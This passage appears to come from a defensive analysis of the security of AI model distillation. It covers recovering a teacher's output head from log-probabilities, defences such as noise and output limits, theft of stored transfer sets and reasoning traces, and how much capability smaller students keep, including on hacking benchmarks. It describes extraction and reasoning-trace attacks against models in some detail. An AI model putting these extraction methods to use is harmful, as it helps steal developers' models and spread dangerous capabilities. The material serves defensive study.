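Someone who has the output head can work out the hidden state from the teacher's log-probabilities. In the toy model, suppose the teacher returns log-probabilities for "mug", "cup" and "glass". Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the same unknown amount, so only the differences between them are useful. "Mug" is 2.0 above "glass", and their rows in the output head differ by (1.0, 0), so the first number in the hidden state must be 2. "Mug" is 0.3 above "cup", and their rows differ by (−0.1, 0.5), so the second number must be 1. Multiplying the output head by this hidden state also gives the logits of "thermos" and "violin", which the teacher did not return.

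Two unknown numbers required two differences, and therefore three log-probabilities. In general, a width of *d* requires *d* + 1 log-probabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on seven open models and counted the distribution as recovered when the median KL divergence over 64 positions fell below a millionth of a nat.

| Teacher | Width *d* | Log-probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,049 |
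| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 2,561 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,840 | 3,841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 5,121 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The two Llama models passed at *d* because their error was already tiny there, though exact recovery still takes *d* + 1. The researchers didn't test smaller numbers for the Gemma models.

The surveyed distillation studies used lists 14 to about 500 times shorter than this threshold. For a teacher with a width of 8,192, a top-64 list is 128 times too short, so even someone who has the output head can't determine the hidden state from it.

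### Why storing hidden states gives away the output head

A trainer that rebuilds logits from stored hidden states, like DeepSeek's, needs its own copy of the teacher's output head. An attacker who takes over the trainer can therefore copy the exact matrix, rather than collect logits and recover it only up to an unknown change of basis.

Feature matching uses hidden states without the output head. Withholding the head gives little protection if log-probabilities for the same positions also leave the enclave. In the toy model, the hidden state (2, 1) and the gap of 7.0 between "mug" and "violin" give one equation for the difference between the head's rows for those two tokens. A second position with a different hidden state gives another equation, and together they determine the difference. A real model needs *d* suitable positions for each pair of tokens, and even top-*k* lists would supply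 them for common tokens. The rows can then be recovered except for a shift shared by all of them, which has no effect on the teacher's probabilities.

A developer that exports hidden states alongside probabilities should therefore assume that it has also exported the output head. To keep the head secret, the developer has to send short lists of probabilities without the hidden states.

### How far later work has got

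The change of basis leaves 67 million values undetermined in an output head with a width of 8,192. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the output head, which places it on a sphere. The output head then stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Researchers have found that fitting this ellipse reduces the ambiguity to a rotation, which halves the number of undetermined values.

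Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated what this would take for a model of that width. An outsider would need 33.6 million full outputs, which would cost about $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. An internal run with full logits produces that many in the first 0.3% of its 10 billion tokens, so an attacker inside the company would not have to pay for them, but the computation would still be an obstacle. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, the researchers estimated that the fit would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but they warned against relying on the exact figure and left open whether a faster method exists.

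Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that no analysis of logits can remove the rotation, because rotating every hidden state and adjusting the output head to compensate leaves all the logits unchanged. Khilar also looked one layer deeper in a toy network with a width of 64 and found that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no outsider could recover them.

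That finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The toy network's inputs used only 8 of the 64 dimensions, and the 1,792 weights applied only to the other 56, so the proportion follows from how Khilar built the network. A thief could also make a working copy without the weights that never affect the output. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove recovery impossible for realistic models.

Other researchers have recovered deeper layers under much easier conditions. In January 2026, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* gave proofs for a simplified attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. By December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had recovered an equivalent of a complete block, the repeating unit of a language model (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). The recovered block's outputs matched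 the original's to within 1%, even in low-precision arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to the work.

Their largest block had about a million weights, roughly a millionth as many as the hypothetical teacher has. They could also feed it any numbers they liked and see the full vector it returned. A language model accepts only tokens, and its logits come out after many successive blocks. Developers therefore have a reason to refuse any request that lets a caller insert its own vectors or read intermediate ones.

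In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for structure across whole sequences. They made large tables of logits, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation, and found that a small number of rows could approximate all the others. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

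In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) gave an efficient algorithm that learns a model's output distribution from full logits. It copies the model's behaviour without finding any of its weights. As basic rows are added, the approximation must improve much faster than it does in practice for the guarantee to hold. In the 1-billion-weight model they measured, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many basic rows. They demonstrated the algorithm on an 8-million-weight model trained on children's stories, and the copy wrote readable but muddled sentences.

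None of this work has used a commercial language model's tokens and log-probabilities to recover any weight below the output head. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further. But within 2026, research progressed from recovering an attention layer to recovering a full block, which suggests that developers shouldn't count on this limit lasting.

### Defences and what they cost the student

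Sending fewer probabilities is the most dependable defence because it withholds the information instead of disguising it. How much this harms the student depends on the distillation method, and a well-designed loss function can recover much of the information left out.

Rounding protects the output head much less. Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of two LLaMA models running in 16-bit arithmetic to within two dimensions. Coarser rounding of hidden states needn't hurt the student much. Khanbayov and Kurban rounded them to eight bits and measured a reconstruction error of only 0.0002. But that was almost ten million times the error on an artificial teacher, so a developer has to test rounding on the real teacher.

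Adding random noise to the logits makes the recovered output head less accurate but doesn't easily hide the model's width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered head grew in proportion to the noise, but the recovered width was correct at every noise level. If the noise is new each time, a caller can also reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the logits.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) generate the noise from the hidden state and a secret key in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* The same prompt always gets the same noise, so repeating the prompt doesn't help an attacker. Their preferred version first passes the logits through the softplus function, log(1 + *e*<sup>*x*</sup>), which preserves their order but shrinks the differences between low ones. They tried to recover the width of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, after each treatment.

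| Treatment of the logits | MMLU score | KL divergence between original and altered distributions | Width hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 0 | No |
| Noise on a quarter of the tokens | 55.28% | 0.12 | Yes |
| Noise on half of the tokens | 53.65% | 0.22 | Yes |
| Softplus, then noise on a quarter of the tokens | 56.55% | 3.27 | Yes |

The softplus version suits a public service, where most customers want good answers and never look at the unlikely tokens. It would be a poor choice for distillation, because the student trains on the probabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a 0.6-billion-weight student on Qwen3-8B's top-64 lists. The softplus targets would be about four times as far from the teacher's true distribution as that student was after training.

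Plain noise distorts the probabilities much less. The developer can also generate text from the clean logits and add noise only to the exported copy, which avoids the drop in MMLU score. But Boyle and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated averaging could defeat plain noise, and they tested their defences with only 10,000 prompts. In a run of 10 billion tokens, a thief would have a million times as many positions to average over.

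Developers could instead disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768 by adding columns to the output head and feeding them random numbers. The added signal is too weak to change the model's predictions much, so a student would lose little. However, the genuine columns are still present in the logits, and the method hides only their number.

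Adding noise to the logits has another weakness in internal distillation, because the thief may have access to the system that trains the student. Any key that lets that system remove the noise also lets the thief remove it. A developer that needs full logits would do better to train the student inside the enclave than to export altered logits.

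## What could a thief do with the stored teacher outputs alone?

Stored outputs reveal at most a small part of the teacher's weights, but a thief who wants the teacher's abilities may not need the weights. The developer's student learns those abilities from the transfer set, and anyone who copies the set can train another student on it.

Suppose a thief uses the 10 billion tokens of text from the smaller run described earlier to train a 30-billion-weight model that another company has published. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 1.8 × 10²¹ in total. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 1,250 hours, and 64 of them would finish within a day. The stolen text takes up 40 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

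A thief with only the stored outputs still gets less than one who steals the weights, because the outputs can't be used to answer new prompts or score what the thief's student writes. What there is to steal also depends on the developer's distillation method. Training on the teacher's text leaves all the teacher's answers on disk, whereas the logs of an on-policy run contain mostly the writing of the developer's student, perhaps with the teacher's scores attached.

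### What outsiders already collect

Rivals work hard to get teacher outputs through the public interfaces. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

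An internal set of 10 billion tokens would be roughly as large as some of these hauls, and a thief could copy it in one go. The outside companies have to spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switch routes when a developer blocks one.

The advisory is good evidence that rivals want the outputs, but some of its details may be unreliable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

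Reasoning traces are especially hard for outsiders to get because most developers show users only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models by sending them requests. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption, compromise a database or reach stored conversations. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests in two days, though that is the number of attempts, not successes.

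Developers have since made this much harder. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90 to 99%.

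These defences work at the public interface, so they don't protect a file on the developer's own disks. As the defences improve, rivals have more reason to steal the file. The US think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage and unauthorised distillation as separate ways of catching up, but someone who stole a transfer set would be doing both.

### What an internal set adds

An internal set can hold the teacher's full reasoning traces as plain text, without the summaries or safeguards applied to public outputs. These traces may contain secrets. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes research on 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning that developers had unknowingly shared in public repositories. The researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, or roughly one item for every 570 blocks. They also found hazardous information in the reasoning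 behind some safe refusals. An internal set built from invented prompts might hold fewer personal details, but one built from real work could expose passwords and customers' data along with the teacher's skills.

The stored outputs may also include the teacher's token probabilities, which public interfaces often withhold. These are easiest to use if the thief's student model divides text into tokens the same way the teacher does. Otherwise the thief has to convert them to the student's vocabulary or train on the text alone.

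Much of the remaining value is in work the developer has already done. Engineers choose prompts that are hard enough to be useful, discard wrong answers and remove duplicates. Outsiders who query the model have to do this themselves, and also check whether a developer who suspects them has deliberately spoiled the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who ask a model to grade answers and explain its criteria in full. The developer's stored dataset may already include such grades, along with problems and checked answers that a thief could reuse for reinforcement learning.

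The teacher that produced an internal dataset may also refuse less often than the model customers use. A developer can distil from a version that hasn't finished safety training, or divide the work between teachers, as Reflection did for Beam. A thief who took only the outputs of Beam's reasoning teacher could miss the safety lessons in the other teacher's outputs. Even when the teacher refuses dangerous requests, the thief can delete the refusals before training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of their source's safety training.

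### How much the exact reasoning is worth

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports an experiment on how much full traces add to the summaries that users see. The teacher, a GPT-6 Astra-class model, did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the full traces, gave both a light round of reinforcement learning, and tested them on two measures of cybersecurity skill. One of these, ExploitBench, tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers.

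日本時事新聞 gives the scores. The largest reasoning budget allowed about 520,000 tokens, on a weighted count.

| Stage of training | Reasoning budget | Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Largest | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
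| After reinforcement learning | Largest | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces always did better than the student trained on summaries. It did worse with a small budget after reinforcement learning, perhaps because a student that imitates long reasoning uses up the budget before it finishes. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, while the two students finished 8 points apart.

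The teacher's work was defensive, yet training on its full traces made the student better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concludes that large quantities of full traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that apply well beyond that work. A developer therefore can't assume that harmless prompts make a transfer set harmless. The experiment used only one student model, and OpenAI plans to test others. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, which supports its practice of hiding reasoning from customers.

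Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found less benefit in the hidden traces. They point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, but a real attacker would carry on training. When they included further reinforcement learning, data that anyone can easily get from current public interfaces improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct approximate traces.

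The two results may differ because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested security skills, while Javaheri and colleagues studied reasoning. If their finding holds more widely, exact traces mainly save a thief some training, and replacing them with summaries would protect a transfer set less than one would expect from OpenAI's scores.

### Whether the text is enough without logits

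Some researchers, including Stanislav Fort in July 2026, think distilling a model without its logits is very inefficient. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memorandum that foreign companies can't replicate the full capabilities of US models this way. They can, however, build similar models and sell them more cheaply.

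Fort's objection applies most strongly to outsiders, who must get every token through an interface. It is much weaker for an internal set that contains logits or probabilities. If text is a very inefficient way to learn, a rival could do more with a stolen set that includes probabilities than the outside campaigns have achieved.

The experiments described earlier suggest that a thief could gain a lot from the text alone. In the Samsung study, training on the teacher's full distribution improved a small student only slightly more than training on plain text, and Nie and colleagues' students recovered more of the teacher's added maths skill from generated text than from full logits. OpenAI's students also learned from text. These studies cover only a few models and tasks, so they don't refute Fort, but they give a developer little reason to guard the probabilities closely while leaving the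 text in ordinary storage.

Needing more tokens also matters less to a thief, because someone else has already paid to generate them. An outsider who needs ten times as many tokens has to send ten times as many requests, which costs ten times as much and creates more chances of detection. A thief who copies a finished set of 10 billion tokens avoids this because they don't have to send any requests.

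### How security standards treat outputs

The draft SL5 standard lists model outputs among a developer's critical assets, but its egress cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs. At the 1 GB a day used earlier, the cap would delay theft of the uncompressed teacher for 1,000 days but theft of the compressed transfer set for only about two.

RAND's two reports don't quite cover transfer sets either. The first is about weights. In the second, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name computing power, data and algorithms as the main inputs to AI, and focus on algorithms. A transfer set is data, but its mix of subjects, choice of prompts and filtering also reveal part of the developer's method to a rival. The researchers describe such insights as compact and easy to pass on, which makes them both valuable and hard to secure.

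They allow a developer to choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That gap would be dangerous for a transfer set, because anyone who got past the weaker defences could train a student on the set without attacking the better-protected teacher.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) deals with outputs more directly. It is an individual proposal, with no official standing, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It classes logits, log-probabilities, hidden states and exposed reasoning traces as sensitive information that may need stricter release rules than ordinary answers. It also describes a user who has a valid login, works on an approved machine and makes a request the system supports, but has no right to export so much data. An engineer on a distillation team could easily be in this position, with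 good reason to read some of the transfer set but not to take all of it.

Das proposes holding sensitive output in a protected area until a checkpoint approves each release. Approval depends on who is asking, where the data will go and how much that person has already received. The checkpoint needs a counter that an attacker can't reset by restoring an older copy of the system. This would suit an internal set of teacher outputs well, because an engineer can usually check its quality from a few hundred records. However, Das's sample code keeps the counter in an ordinary database, without hardware protection against such a reset. The design also doesn't stop people from distilling the ordinary answers they are allowed to collect.

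### Handling rules and what they cost

The most reliable way to protect outputs is not to store them. A developer that has the teacher score the student's text live, as Xiaomi does, can discard the scores after each update. However, it must run the teacher throughout training and cannot train a second student from the same data.

A developer that does store outputs can leave some of them out, but its own student then loses the same information as a thief's student would. In OpenAI's experiment, replacing full traces with summaries lowered the student's score by 8 to 10 points on each test at the largest budget. Leaving out the probabilities may hurt the student less, especially if it is already well trained. But removing top-64 lists shrinks the set almost a hundredfold, which makes it much easier to smuggle out. Automatic scans for passwords and personal details have little effect on the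 student's performance, though they will miss some and may remove harmless text.

Encryption protects the set if somebody steals a disk or a backup, and it adds little overhead on modern hardware. It doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the training job, because that job needs the key. The developer can reduce the damage by encrypting each part separately and releasing each key only when training reaches that part. If engineers have to go back and repeat steps, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, the job needs the earlier keys again. The developer also has to guard the keys, and if it loses one, it has to generate that part of the set again.

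A developer can limit access by project, so that the maths team can't read the programming team's data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this separation as the central principle for protecting know-how, but warn that the strictest versions restrict daily work more than guarding weights does. Engineers can't easily reuse another team's examples or help to find faults in them. The final training job may still need data from every subject, so the developer has to treat permission to change that job's code as access to the whole set. AWS's escrow bucket suggests a useful compromise, in which engineers inspect a small random sample and a separate job trains on the full set.

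Tighter access also makes oversight harder. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding reasoning from customers because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong. The same objection applies inside a company, where safety reviewers need to read some of the teacher's traces. Giving only the distillation team access would prevent this.

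Setting a deletion date for a stored set of teacher outputs limits how long a thief has to find it. The cost of replacing a deleted set depends mainly on its size. If the teacher's text cost $20 per million tokens to generate, replacing 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000, but replacing 10 trillion would cost $200 million, more than twice what RAND reports for training GPT-4. A developer could therefore delete small sets soon after training but would be reluctant to delete large ones. Deletion also removes evidence that investigators would need if they later suspected someone had poisoned the data. If each set has its own encryption key, the developer can make all the encrypted copies unreadable at once by destroying the key, but this doesn't affect any copy that an engineer has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

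The last measure helps trace a theft. A developer can plant a few marked records in its internal set, with invented details that differ in each team's copy. The US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a customer is distilling, but a developer can't do that to a whole internal set because its own student would learn the errors. If it added 300 marked records to a set of 333,000 answers, a thief who took a random tenth of one copy would get about 30 of them. If a rival's model later completed those details correctly, the developer would know which copy had leaked.

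Marking records in the transfer set helps detect theft only if the rival's student memorises them, and a thief could remove many of them by rewriting or filtering the text. If the developer's own student also memorises them, the developer couldn't tell whether the rival had stolen the transfer set or distilled the student through its public interface. The developer could exclude the marked records from its own training, but the training job would need a list of them, and an insider who copied the list would know which records to delete.

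## How much of the teacher's capability does the student keep?

A stolen student is worth as much as the things it can do, so a developer needs to know how much of the teacher's capability survives distillation. The simplest measure divides the student's score on a test by the teacher's. Ma and colleagues, at Xiaomi, count only the improvement that distillation made:

share of gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

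The two measures can differ widely. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, Xiaomi's 30-billion-weight student went from 45.4% to 51.5%, and its teacher scored 54.8%. Because the student was already fairly good at maths, it finished with 94% of the teacher's score but closed only 64% of the gap. The share of the gap closed shows how well the method works. The final score matters more for security, since a thief gets everything the student can do, including what it could do before distillation.

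### Students as large as their teachers

Xiaomi's results are among the most detailed for 2026, but each teacher is the same size as its student.

| Student | Test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | AIME 2025, maths | 45.4% | 54.8% | 51.5% | 64% |
| 30 billion weights | AIME 2026, maths | 54.5% | 63.7% | 65.3% | 118% |
| 30 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 35.8% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 95% |
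| 309 billion weights | HMMT 2025, maths | 76.9% | 82.6% | 84.4% | 132% |
| 309 billion weights | IFBench, following instructions | 55.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 84% |
| 309 billion weights | SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% | 88% |

On-policy distillation gave the smaller student nearly all of what the teachers had gained from their specialist training, closing 94% of the gap on average. Training the student on the teachers' text instead closed 82% on average, and only 65% in software repair. A second round of on-policy distillation, with new teachers trained from the first student, raised the average to 99%.

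A few students scored higher than their teachers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since AIME has only 30 problems, but a developer shouldn't treat the teacher's score as a ceiling.

### Students much smaller than their teachers

Some of the clearest public figures on how much capability a much smaller student keeps come from DeepSeek's January 2025 release of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that it had curated with R1, using only text, without any probabilities.

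| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these three students kept 91% of R1's maths score with 5% of its weights, while the smallest kept 36% of the score. On GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the smallest student scored only nine points above random guessing. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight base model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's text, and it scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024.

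Alibaba's Qwen3 report, from May 2025, makes a similar comparison for on-policy distillation. An 8-billion-weight student that had already trained on a larger model's text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7%.

More recent teacher-student pairs are harder to find. Google distils its Flash models, but its Gemini 2.5 report doesn't name the teacher, so comparing Pro with Flash can't show how much capability Flash got from Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports more than 40 teachers but doesn't list their sizes or scores. DeepSeek's three models from 2026 allow a comparison across sizes within one company, but not between teacher and student, because *DeepSeek-V4* describes specialised models as the teachers.

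| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion | 552 billion |
| Weights used per token | 49 billion | 13 billion | 8 to 16 billion |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 55.2% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad exam | 73.5% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 92.4% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 62.7% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
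| Terminal-Bench 4.0, expert command-line tasks | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.2% |

The SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro scores are from before post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning and distillation. The count above excludes the 196 billion weights in V4.1-Flash's separate memory table.

V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's weights but gets 97% of its score on GPQA Diamond and 55% of its score on short factual questions. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size and finds that it roughly catches up in reasoning when it can write longer traces. Raising the setting that controls how long V4.1-Flash reasons from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight difficult tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone who has a small student model can therefore recover some of the missing ability by letting it reason for longer, but this won't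 supply facts it never learned.

V4.1-Flash also beats the much larger V4-Pro on both software tests. DeepSeek credits nearly all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better data and practice tasks, since the training methods hardly changed. For a student model, a more recent training recipe can matter more than size.

OpenAI's models show the same trend. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This shows how fast cheaper models catch up, but not whether OpenAI distilled Sol from Astra or how much smaller Sol is.

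### What sets the limit

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how a student's performance depends on its size, its data and its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. Their measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*(*y*) over held-out text, so lower is better. The law they fitted is

*L*<sub>S</sub> = *L*<sub>T</sub> + *G* × (*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

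with

*G* = *L*<sub>T</sub><sup>−*c*₀</sup> × (1 + (*L*<sub>T</sub> / (*d*₁ × *L*<sub>alone</sub>))<sup>1/*f*₁</sup>)<sup>−*c*₁*f*₁</sup>

*L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> are the losses of the student and the teacher. *N* is the number of weights in the student, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *L*<sub>alone</sub> is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

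The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The expression in brackets shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. With unlimited tokens, *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> disappears but *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> remains, so more data can't fully make up for a small student.

*G* depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could learn alone. As the teacher improves, *L*<sub>T</sub> falls, but *G* rises because the teacher becomes harder to imitate. At first the fall in *L*<sub>T</sub> outweighs the rise in *G*. Past a certain point the rise in *G* is larger, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, and that larger students have stronger optimal teachers. The developer's flagship may therefore be the wrong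 teacher for a model that has to run on a phone.

The law predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. However, its penalty is always positive, so it never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data and computing power, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A frontier developer usually meets the second condition. Below the threshold, distillation gives it a good small model with less computing power, but doesn't make that model more capable than its size allows.

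The computation needed to run the teacher also limits the amount of training data. Reading or writing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. If the hypothetical trillion-weight teacher uses all its weights for every token, scoring 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, about 11 times as many as training a 30-billion-weight student on them.

The experiments trained each model to predict English web text. They didn't cover reasoning traces, reinforcement learning or students that write their own training text. Models with a small difference in average loss can also differ greatly in one skill, and the skills that matter most for security are rare in ordinary text.

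### How far small models trail on dangerous tasks

DeepSeek's three models took the same cybersecurity tests, and the gap between large and small varied widely.

| Test | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | V4-Flash as a share of V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.3% | 76.7% | 92% | 88.1% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 56.4% | 30.9% | 55% | 62.8% |
| ExploitGym | 5.4% | 1.8% | 33% | 15.3% |

V4-Flash trailed V4-Pro most on the hardest tasks. Judging it only by its 97% on GPQA Diamond would have overestimated its hacking ability. But its successor, V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many weights as V4-Pro, beat V4-Pro on all three tests and nearly tripled its score on ExploitGym. V4.1-Flash still trailed the strongest closed model in DeepSeek's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 33.7% on ExploitGym.

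Anthropic's models also differ more in hacking than in general ability. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, at AI research and development. But the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test Anthropic reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, also describes the cheaper Sonnet 5 as "significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5".

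One reason may be what the developer chose to teach. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks their skill comes from general ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes part of the model's weakness in hacking and biology to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Mythos isn't identified as the teacher of the other two in any of these assessments, so they show how far one company's models can differ, not how much capability is lost in distillation.

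OpenAI treats all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so its cheaper models aren't necessarily safe. The three are the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. They may still differ in skill, because Sol could be far above the threshold for "High" and Luna only just over it.

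The US standards agency NIST found that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than any earlier open model NIST names. K3 was still far behind the leading US models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If K3 did learn that way, it might have picked up general skills without the hacking skills to match.

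But the allegation is unproven, and the weakness didn't last. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, according to Kimi's announcement. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. After the extra training, a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A student that is poor at hacking after distillation could improve in the same way if its owner or a thief has the computing power and the practice tasks.

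There is less public evidence on biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 poses no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, but this doesn't show how large any gap between them is. Developers do test smaller models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for example, has sections on biological risk, autonomy and cybersecurity. But there seems to be no published test that gives a student and its own named teacher the same biology tasks. There seems to be none for hacking either, since OpenAI's November experiment compared two students with each other and not with their teacher.

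A developer that wants to fill this gap should test what a student can be made to do, as well as what it does on release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, fine-tuning them (training them further on narrower material) to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For a student that might be stolen, this kind of test is a better guide to the risk than a test of the finished model with its refusals in place.

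### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Distillation lets the developer decide again what a model learns, most easily by removing dangerous subjects from the transfer set. The best recent measurement of how well such filtering works comes from Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, although that model is a retrained K3 rather than a distilled student.

Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability kept rising during post-training and traced the rise to security material in a general data set and security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of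 its choice.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

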